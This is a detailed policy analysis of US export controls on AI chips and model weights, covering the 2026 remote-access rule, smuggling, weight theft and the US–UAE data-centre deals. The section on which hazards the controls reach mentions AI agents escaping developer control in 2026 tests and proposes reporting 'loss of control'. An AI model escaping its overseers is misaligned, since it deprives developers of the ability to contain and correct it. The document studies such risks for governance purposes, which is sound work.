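Chinese developers used this freedom. In July 2026 the US government said that one of them, Moonshot, had bought systems with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and rented foreign cloud services to help train its models (Ferreira 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). In early November, Hess reported that the company was looking to rent more chips in Europe (Hess 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). The House of Representatives had already voted 369 to 22 for a bill to control remote access (Introl, *BIS Export Policy Shift*).

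### What the November rule requires

The bureau's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips to get a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies. Under the export regulations, knowing this includes being aware that it is highly probable. The bureau will decide applications case by case. The rule does not reclassify renting computing power as exporting.

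If a data centre takes on such a customer after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs the licence. Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) warns that the bureau makes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal.

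The threshold uses a measure called total processing performance, or TPP, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, this is about 1,000 × 16 = 16,000. Supply becomes significant above a combined TPP of 12 million:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

The 750 H100s that one data centre may supply without a licence have less than a hundredth of the computing capacity at which Biden's 2023 order required owners to report a cluster. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would take about 13 months to reach 10^25 operations and more than ten years to reach 10^26, so no developer could train a large frontier model on them in a reasonable time.

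The new rule makes it harder to split the work between sites than the 2023 order did, because it adds up the chips in "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. A developer could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected companies and coordinate them itself. After the public comment period ends on 19 January 2027, the bureau may have to settle whether that coordination makes the sites "linked".

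A customer counts as Chinese if its headquarters, or those of its ultimate parent company, are in China, including Hong Kong, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company is covered. The same test applies to Macau and to more than 20 other countries under American arms embargoes, such as Iran and North Korea. A Singaporean company in which a Chinese investor holds only a small stake is probably not covered, because the investor is not its parent. But exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories must still investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries.

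Intermediaries make this difficult. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, on behalf of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The rule covers computing power supplied "to or for" a Chinese company, directly or indirectly, so it should apply here, but the data centre's owner would still have to find out who the company named on the contract was acting for.

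The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which videos or products to show users. A company could rent thousands of chips for this purpose and use some to train a language model at night. An operator that cannot read its customer's code might not notice.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for any advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, as Stan (2026) explains in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

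| Situation | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary buys 1,000 H100s | Licence | Licence |
| A Malaysian company buys them to serve Malaysian customers | No licence in practice | Licence |
| A Norwegian data centre buys them to rent to a Chinese developer | No licence, as the bureau then read the rules | Licence |
| An American developer installs them in Malaysia for its own use | No licence in practice | No licence, subject to monthly reports |
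| An American developer installs them in Texas | No licence | No licence |

A Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States also seems to fall outside the new rule, because nobody exports or re-exports anything, or transfers it within a foreign country. The unfinished 2024 proposal on cloud companies' foreign customers would have covered that case.

### Evidence from Chinese laboratories

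Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the company expects this interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas computing power. A rival, Z.AI, had hoped to release its next flagship model by the end of 2026, but the new rule could delay it until at least early 2027.

These are forecasts from unnamed sources, and the rule had been in force for only a week. Moonshot's estimate also assumes that it loses all its overseas access, although the bureau may grant some licences. But other evidence suggests that a shortage of computing power was already holding the company back. In July it stopped accepting new subscribers to its Kimi K3 model because it lacked the chips to serve them, according to Shen (2026) in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*. Asian data centres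 have begun approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones. The hourly price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7 per cent in the weeks after the end of October, which fits a loss of Chinese demand, though rental prices change for many reasons.

The rule's effect is hard to separate from that of American companies' efforts to stop distillation. One of the people who spoke to The Business Times blamed Z.AI's delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. Distillation can also help developers get round the chip controls, because a developer that can copy some of a rival's abilities needs fewer chips to reach the same level. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company documents and government records and found increasingly sophisticated methods of distilling American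 models.

Z.AI also has a technical response to the controls. In late November it released a model built on an existing one with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models three or four times larger. If that holds up, the controls will cause a shorter delay than Moonshot's estimate suggests. A six-month delay would still be long in this field, but the United States would have to keep tightening the rules to maintain it.

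### Smuggling and enforcement

Buyers can evade a licence requirement by lying. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little outsiders know about the trade. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips.

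The largest suspected case involves Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says that some of the chips may have gone to China. According to Compute Law Blog, civil penalties can reach $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. The second limit matters more for a company dealing in billions, but American authorities must first find the chips.

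One proposal is to verify each chip's approximate location remotely. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of the server. Suppose the server is in Singapore and the owner says the chip is across the border in Johor. If the chip were in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the reply would take at least 26 milliseconds. An owner could make a chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but couldn't make it seem closer, because the signal can't be sped up. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key, and a slow network can make an honest owner look suspicious.

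The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require such a safeguard on exported chips within a year of becoming law. The text that a House committee approved in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), lets the Commerce Department choose among methods, including "periodic on-site audits" instead of electronic checks. Rehman, who stresses that she has no legal training, objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand, and that a year is too long to wait. The objection about predictable visits is sound, and nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for the same reason.

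Checking where chips are located would help against smuggling but not against remote rental, because a chip in Johor that trains a model for a company in Beijing is where its owner says it is. Detecting such rentals still requires examining the customer.

### The defence bill

Sponsors want to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The package contained three measures on China in July, when Beijing condemned the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*).

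The most important of the three bills is the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's approval was the last the sponsors needed to add the three bills, and that congressional leaders could publish the full text within days. Congress had not yet passed the act. A statutory ban would be harder for a president to trade away in negotiations with Beijing than a bureau policy is. It would also remove the bureau's discretion, so the bureau could no longer attach conditions to those sales.

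### Which hazards the controls reach

Export controls affect dangerous capabilities by limiting who can get enough chips to develop them. A six-month delay in training also delays a dangerous model by six months, whether or not the developer plans to release it. No other measure in force affects a foreign company so early in development.

But the controls do not apply to the developers behind the breaches of 2026, because a laboratory that trains and tests its models in the United States exports nothing. If OpenAI had run its July tests in Norway, the chips would have needed no licence, and in Malaysia OpenAI would have qualified for the exemption for American companies. The monthly reports concern chips, so an agent's escape would not appear in them. American export law would also not require a Chinese developer with a licence to test its model, and China's Interim Measures would not apply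 as long as the developer kept the model to itself.

Export controls have a mixed effect on the theft of model weights. They limit how much a thief can do with stolen weights, but running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter fits on two servers with eight H100s each, and a thief could run dozens of copies without coming near the rule's threshold. The controls may also make theft more attractive. A rival can distil a released model but not an internal one, so a developer short of chips and cut off from distillation has more to gain by stealing the weights.

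### Licences with safety conditions

The January conditions on the H200 suggest a way to use export law for safety. If the bureau can require a buyer to screen its customers, it could also require a developer using the chips to test its models for dangerous capabilities before internal use, protect the weights, and report any loss of control within 72 hours. A company that broke a condition would violate export law even if it never released the model. The bureau would need no new treaty and perhaps no new statute, since a model that can break into foreign networks clearly affects national security. Congress has exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from ordinary court review, which makes such conditions hard to challenge but also easy to misuse.

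The exporter or data centre operator would usually hold the licence, while the developer has the information about the model, so the operator would have to write the safety conditions into its rental contract and cut off a customer that broke them. That could work when the operator and developer are separate companies, and an operator that needs more American chips next year has good reason to cooperate. The bureau has the most leverage before a shipment and less once the buyer has all the chips it wants.

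A more basic problem is that under the present rules the conditions would apply mainly to Chinese developers and to companies in five other countries, and not to OpenAI or Anthropic. The governments of those countries could fairly say that the United States was demanding precautions from foreigners that it did not demand at home. China might also forbid its companies to comply, since its Data Security Law already restricts handing data stored in China to foreign law enforcement. The conditions would be easier to defend if Congress first imposed the same duties on American developers, as the FRONTIER Act would do for incident reports. The bureau could then apply equivalent terms abroad, and keep the exemption for American companies in Malaysia only if they met those terms.

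Each added condition would make American chips less attractive. Chinese manufacturers are building their own AI chips, and Beijing has restricted imports of Nvidia chips to help them. According to Ferreira, Moonshot evaded both the Chinese and the American restrictions, which suggests that Chinese chips are not yet good enough or plentiful enough. While that remains true, the United States can impose demanding conditions on its customers. Once a Malaysian operator can buy a comparable chip from Huawei, it could choose a supplier that doesn't ask about testing. Using this leverage to slow China may also erode it, because a developer that expects to lose access to American chips has a strong reason to pay for alternatives.

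China can retaliate with similar controls. In October 2025 it announced that companies abroad would need a Chinese licence to export goods containing even small amounts of certain Chinese rare earths, metals that chipmakers and many other manufacturers need. After a trade truce with Washington, it suspended the plan for a year. The plan closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule, so a government that defends the American rule will find it awkward to call the Chinese one unlawful.

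### Objections from the states affected

The territorial and nationality principles give the United States little claim over a chip made in Taiwan and owned by a Malaysian company. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from using American technology on a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality, and a Dutch court ordered an American company's subsidiary in the Netherlands to deliver its equipment despite the restrictions. The United States withdrew them that November.

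The American case is stronger today under the protective principle, because a model that can break into military networks threatens security more directly than a pipeline did. But the rule applies to every data centre that supplies enough computing power to a Chinese company, even if the company uses it to design washing machines. The security argument weakens as the rule covers more harmless work. A requirement to test models and report escapes would at least address the danger more directly.

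In practice the United States doesn't need much agreement on the law. It can punish an operator in Johor without sending officials there, by forbidding American companies and their suppliers to sell it anything more. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion. Singapore's government is reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026), and Malaysia plans to alert its data centres to companies on American blacklists.

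That kind of pressure can make an operator drop a customer, but American officials would still need the host government's consent to inspect exported chips or check that a safety condition is being met. Checking a safety condition is also more intrusive. An inspector can count chips in an afternoon, but would have to question a developer's staff and read its internal records to judge how it tests its models, and many of those records may be in another country.

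## The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule and the theft of model weights

Controls on chips slow down a developer that has to train its own model, but not one that steals the weights of a finished model. In January 2025, in the last week of Biden's presidency, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which tried to control the weights themselves. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced plans to rescind it.

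### Theft without a release

A one-terabyte portable drive, which costs about $100, can hold the weights of a trillion-parameter model. The weights are worth stealing as soon as training produces them. An employee could copy them onto such a drive, or a hacker could steal them from another continent. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice. The thief can then run the model without the developer's monitoring and train away its safeguards.

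A law that applies only once a model is released does not cover the theft of its weights before then. The developer has not supplied the model to anyone, and the thief is unlikely to comply with rules for providers. If the developer meant to keep the model for its own research, such a law would never have required it to protect the weights.

### How secure the leading developers are

Researchers usually measure the security of model weights against five levels defined in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal staff. Level 5 could plausibly defeat the top-priority operations of the world's most capable hacking institutions, according to the abstract of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The 2024 study also identified 38 distinct attack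 methods, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a co-author's security company. The study is too old to describe companies' present defences.

In 2026 the newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies at roughly level 3, which is not designed to stop state attackers. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) suggests only that most frontier developers might already be taking the measures that its lower levels require. Both are outsiders' estimates, but if they are about right, the leading developers are least protected against the best-funded and most patient attackers.

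They have not promised much more in their published plans. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an assessment by the watchdog AI Lab Watch, found that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect its weights against states, and that it did not seem on track to do so in time. Google DeepMind's plans stopped at level 4. Companies revise these plans often, so the details may have changed.

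Reported incidents at the leading companies have involved technical information and access to models. In 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Being able to query a model gives an outsider much less than having its weights, because the developer can end the access.

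In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online after the company had shared them with researchers, and in 2024 an employee of a Mistral customer leaked a version of one of Mistral's models. In both cases an outsider already had a copy. Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of weights that a leading developer had kept to itself. This is only mildly reassuring, because a developer might not detect a theft and often has no duty to announce one.

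A rival can also copy part of a model's ability through distillation, without taking the weights. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the security firm Xint found that a flaw in an OpenAI process let researchers move reasoning traces, the model's written working, between models. Such traces could make distillation cheaper.

### What the rule controlled

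The rule created a new export classification, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning. Sending those weights from the United States to any other country would have required a licence, and so would passing them on abroad. The requirement would have applied to both released and unreleased models, except those whose weights the developer had published for everyone.

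The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) exempted published weights from the licence requirement. The bureau knew of no open-weight model above the threshold and judged that the benefits of open models, including for safety research, outweighed their risks for the time being. A company could therefore publish weights to the whole world without a licence, but could not send them privately to one foreign customer without one. The bureau also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, because it thought nobody would bother to steal one. This meant that the control would loosen automatically as open models improved.

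The threshold would have been too high by 2026. According to Kaplan, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, so the rule would not have controlled their weights.

The rule's requirements depended on where a company had its headquarters as well as where the chips or weights were going. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the regulatory text, which divided the world into three groups.

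| Destination | Advanced chips | Controlled weights |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Norway, Taiwan and the UK | No licence for companies based in the group, if they certified how they would use the chips | No licence for companies based in the group, if they stored the weights securely |
| Most other countries, including Brazil, India and Poland | Licences up to a national allocation; separate, larger limits for approved companies | Presumed refusal for local companies; no licence for companies from the first group that stored the weights securely |
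| China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes, plus Macau | Presumed refusal | Presumed refusal |

A country in the middle group could receive chips with a total processing performance of 790 million, or about 50,000 H100s, between 2025 and 2027. It could double that allocation by signing an arrangement with the US government on export controls, clean energy and technology security, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

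The bureau meant these allocations to allow any model "short of the frontier", but the numbers were looser than that. At 40 per cent utilisation, the calculation is:

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2 × 10^19 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (2 × 10^19) = 5 million seconds, or about 58 days

A country that put its whole allocation into one cluster could therefore have trained a model at the threshold in two months. The control on weights was a second safeguard for that case.

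### An unreleased model trained in India

The bureau added a new foreign direct product rule to extend the control to weights produced abroad. The rule treated weights as a product of the data centre that trained them, so if the chips there were subject to American export law, the weights were too. It could therefore cover a model trained on chips made in Taiwan with American chipmaking tools, even if the company training it had no American staff, owners or customers.

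Suppose a company based in Mumbai bought 50,000 H100s under India's allocation and spent about four months training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It decided never to release the model and let only its own engineers use it. The weights would have come under American export law as soon as training produced them. But the company would have needed no licence to keep using the model on the same machines, because it had not exported or transferred the weights.

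If the company then copied the weights to a server at its Nairobi office, that would have been a re-export requiring a licence, which the bureau would have refused by default because the company's headquarters were outside the first group. Its engineers in Nairobi could still have used the model over the internet, since the rule placed no new restrictions on remote access. If an employee stole the weights and took them to Moscow, they would have broken American law even though the model, the company and the employee had never been in the United States.

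The rule would thus have covered an unreleased foreign model that the EU AI Act and China's Interim Measures do not cover. But it applied to the movement of the weights, so it would not have required the company to test the model or tell anyone what it could do. American officials also could not have arrested the employee in Moscow. They would have had more influence over the company, because it would presumably want more chips.

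If the company had instead rented its chips from a cloud provider, the bureau's guidance would have called for the provider to ask whether the company meant to send the weights abroad. A provider that didn't ask risked becoming an accomplice to an illegal export.

### Security conditions for foreign data centres

Companies that wanted more chips in countries outside the first group could apply to become a "validated end user". By 2027, a company with national approval could have had about 320,000 H100s in a single country without using any of that country's own allocation, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. For a company based outside the first group, approval also depended on an arrangement between its government and the United States.

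Approved companies' data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the American government's security standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Companies had to vet anyone who could enter unescorted, run a programme against insider threats and keep controlled weights on machines that no other organisation used.

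The most interesting condition limited how fast data could leave. Companies had to review every interface through which someone might reach the weights, work out how much output its legitimate purpose required, and cap it there. If the weights could still leak out within six months at that rate, the company had to restrict access to a narrow, well-defined interface. For a one-terabyte model:

10^12 bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

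An ordinary home internet connection is many times faster than that. The condition therefore covered almost any general-purpose connection to the machine, but a chatbot's text, at a few hundred bytes per second for each user, could pass easily.

These measures would have made theft harder, which no criminal statute does directly. The bureau could also enforce them by auditing sites and records and withdrawing a company's approval. Companies would have agreed to the audits in advance, which would have made inspections abroad less of a problem, though the host government could still have objected.

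An approved company also could not train a model above the threshold, "in whole or in part", outside the first group without the bureau's permission. Training itself triggered this restriction, so it applied before there were any weights to steal or release.

Yet the rule imposed no security duty on a developer that kept its weights in its own American data centre and sought no approval for sites abroad. Most frontier developers train their models in their home country, and a thief could steal the weights there.

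### Why Biden's officials wanted it and Trump's did not

The bureau argued that a single theft could do extreme harm. A terrorist group that obtained a model's weights could have permanent access to the model's full abilities, and once one copy had leaked, preventing further copies would be very difficult. The bureau saw the same danger in weights made abroad with American technology. It also thought that restricting the spread of weights would give the government time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards. Foreign customers would lose little, because they could use the models online.

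The Trump administration asserted that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, called Biden's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised "a bold, inclusive strategy" instead, as BABL AI's *Commerce Department Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule, Tightens Global Chip Export Controls* reports.

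The diplomatic complaint had some merit. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the first group, so the rule treated a buyer in Poland differently from one in Germany, although both countries belong to NATO and the EU's single market. But this was mainly an objection to the limits on chips. The administration could have dropped the country groups and kept both a licence requirement for sending unreleased weights to China and the security conditions for storing them abroad.

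### Export control of weights in December 2026

The United States enforces no export licence requirement written specifically for model weights. In May 2025 the bureau said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and would formally rescind and later replace it. It gave no timetable, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*. The Federal Register (2025) lists the rescission as a planned action in that year's regulatory agenda. The remote-access rule of November 2026 concerns chips and the computing power they supply.

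General export law still applies, and unpublished weights probably count as software or technology under it. An American developer would therefore need a licence to send them to a blacklisted company, to a heavily sanctioned country such as Iran, or to anyone it knew would use them to build weapons of mass destruction. It could probably send them to an ordinary commercial firm in Shanghai without a licence, but no leading developer is likely to do that by choice. The loss that matters more in practice is that no export rule now sets a security standard for American companies that store frontier weights in foreign data centres.

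### Prosecuting the thief

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 already allows American prosecutors to charge people who steal unreleased technology. It created two offences, theft of trade secrets and economic espionage. Economic espionage also requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The act covers conduct abroad if the offender is American or if some step towards the crime took place in the United States, such as copying files from a server in California.

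The trade-secrets offence once had a gap much like the one in AI law. In 2012 a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer who had taken source code for Goldman Sachs's trading system. The act then covered only secrets related to a product "produced for or placed in" commerce, and the bank had never meant to sell the system. Congress amended the act that December to cover products and services "used in" commerce or intended for such use. An internal model that writes code for products on sale should meet that test, but a defence lawyer might argue that a pure research model does not.

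The best recent example is Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to a personal account while negotiating to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up. He later founded an AI company in Shanghai. The files described the chips, hardware and software that Google uses to train large models, but did not include model weights. RAND warns that such know-how is harder to guard than weights because it is spread across documents, code and people's memories.

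A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions, finding too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that the theft would benefit China's government, but he upheld the trade-secret convictions (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). Each remaining count carries up to ten years in prison. Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. In October, MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that Ding was appealing against the conviction.

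The ruling leaves prosecutors with a workable charge against an employee who takes weights to a private start-up, though they may struggle to prove espionage. But Ding was arrested in March 2024, 22 months after the thefts began. Documents about data centres take years to turn into a working system, whereas stolen weights would be ready to run within hours. Sentencing the thief several years later would not stop anyone from using the copy.

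The United States could arrest Ding because he lived in California. It can impose sanctions on people it cannot arrest. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Ding's company, the investment firm MiraclePlus and three related funds under a 2023 law on the theft of American trade secrets. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of these entities' shares or bonds. Sanctions make it harder to profit from a theft and may deter investors who need American money, but they would matter less to a foreign intelligence service.

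### Making the victim lock the door

Legislators can regulate developers more easily than thieves, and they can require developers to secure model weights before any are stolen. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires an "adequate level" of cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the machines they run on. If a provider neglects this duty and a thief gets in, the Commission can fine the provider even if the thief is never caught, which gives companies a reason to prevent theft. But like the rest of Article 55, the duty may not cover a model that never reaches the European market.

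The Act does not define "adequate". Under the Code of Practice, each company sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, non-state outsiders, and "other expected threat actors". A frontier developer should surely expect attacks from hostile states, but the Code leaves that judgement to the company. Like the Diffusion Rule, the Code exempts models weaker than the best one available for download from its security commitment.

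California's SB 53, and the New York and Illinois laws that take effect in January, apply more clearly to internal models because they require large developers' frameworks to cover the security of unreleased weights. But they set no minimum level of security. A company that promised level 3 and delivered it would comply, even if a foreign state then stole the weights. Because a company could be fined for promising level 5 and falling short, the laws also give companies a reason to promise less.

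The three laws are weakest after a theft, because a developer has to report the theft only if it leads to death or injury. If someone stole an internal model from a San Francisco laboratory and quietly used it for a year to find software flaws, the developer might not have to report anything to California.

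## The US agreements with the United Arab Emirates on data centres

American officials need a foreign government's consent to inspect a data centre on its territory, and the best time to ask for it is before the chips arrive. In a host-state agreement, the country where a data centre is located accepts binding conditions on the computing power there. These conditions could apply while a model is in training, even if its developer never sells anything.

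The fullest example so far is a set of arrangements between the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In return for advanced American chips, the UAE has accepted security standards and checks on customers, and has promised to invest heavily in the United States. American officials designed the conditions mainly to keep the chips away from China. None of the published documents requires anyone to check that a model is safe during training.

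### From a company contract to a five-gigawatt campus

The arrangements began in April 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. Members of the US Congress had worried about G42's links with Chinese companies. According to Microsoft (2024), it and G42 therefore signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", which they had drafted in close consultation with both governments.

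In November 2025 Microsoft described the agreement as a "binding framework between two private companies", itself and G42. Despite its name, it is not a treaty. It commits both companies to meet or exceed American standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection, customer checks and "responsible AI". Reuters reported in May 2024 that Microsoft could seek financial penalties from G42 through arbitration in London. But if Microsoft chose to overlook a breach, neither government could bring the case in its place. Microsoft's *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024) mentions "support and oversight" by both governments, but their leverage came from the export licences that Microsoft needed.

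The two governments made their own agreement in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi. The published statement, the US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, has four short paragraphs. It refers to "a set of joint commitments" without listing them, and provides for a working group to monitor progress.

On the same visit, the two presidents unveiled plans for a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a capacity of five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. G42 would build the campus and American companies would operate its data centres, according to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the first gigawatt, known as Stargate UAE.

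Chip exports to the UAE followed slowly. Under Biden, Microsoft had obtained licences to ship the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips there, and in September 2025 it received licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reported a month later that the Trump administration had apparently left G42 out of its first approvals. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* records that in November the administration authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

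That is enough to train a frontier model. If each chip performs about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second and G42 achieves 40 per cent of the maximum, the calculation is:

35,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3.5 × 10^19 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19) = 2.9 million seconds, or about 33 days

G42, which is not an American company, could therefore reach the threshold in the American state laws in about a month using machines outside the United States.

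The first Nvidia chips had arrived by May 2026, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reports in December that the first two buildings, with 200 megawatts of capacity, are complete. That is 4 per cent of the planned campus. It matches the 2025 forecast by the UAE's ambassador in Washington, though the embassy has since promised 500 megawatts in 2026 on its website.

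### Chips without a licence

Since 10 July 2026, Emirati government agencies have been able to receive advanced AI chips without a licence, under a rule set out in Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The rule also exempts eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Anthropic is not on the list. Everyone else in the UAE, including state-owned corporations, still needs a licence or a place on the list.

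G42 and its cloud business, Core42, are also on the list, but their approval expires on 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define this phrase. A few days after the rule took effect, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors.

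The rule weakens licensing, which is the easiest way to impose conditions. A licence can require a security audit or a monthly report, and the Commerce Department can refuse the next licence if the buyer does not comply. The text of the rule sets no security standard for the companies on the list and does not require them to report on models. General export law still forbids them to pass chips to prohibited users. The department could presumably also remove a company from the list, but that would be a drastic response to a minor breach such as a late incident report.

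Saudi Arabia has less freedom than the UAE to buy chips, because the July rule does not cover it. Its state-backed AI company, Humain, received the same allowance of 35,000 chips in November 2025, on the same unspecified "security and reporting requirements". Around the same time, the United States and Saudi Arabia concluded the agreements described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). But Humain still needs a licence for each purchase, so the United States could add safety conditions more easily in Saudi Arabia than in the UAE. That may not last, because Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to become the template for other Gulf states.

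The administration seems to prefer such country-by-country deals to a general system. In July the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress it no longer planned to replace the AI Diffusion Rule. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that officials have nevertheless imposed many of the rule's security and customer checks through individual deals. Soliman's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls the wider approach "Compute Diplomacy".

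### What the UAE accepted

The public record contains the subjects of the Emirati commitments and very little of their wording.

| Commitment | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Security standards | Approved buyers follow physical and cybersecurity protocols, with regular audits and outside validation | The protocols, the audit results and the licence conditions |
| Customer checks | Computing power is reserved for large American cloud companies and approved providers | How a provider gains approval |
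| Limits on diversion | Export law, and a general promise of "stringent measures" | The joint commitments of May 2025 |
| Investment in the US | The UAE will build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own | The timetable, and any penalty for falling short |
| Aligned national security rules | A promise to bring Emirati rules closer to American ones | Which rules, and by when |
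| Chip tracking | G42 is piloting a system that shows US officials who uses its chips | Whether G42 must continue it |

The security protocols form what Emirati officials call a Regulated Technology Environment. Al Otaiba (2025) said in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* that it would involve "active oversight by both nations' governments". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) contains the promises on investment and national security rules.

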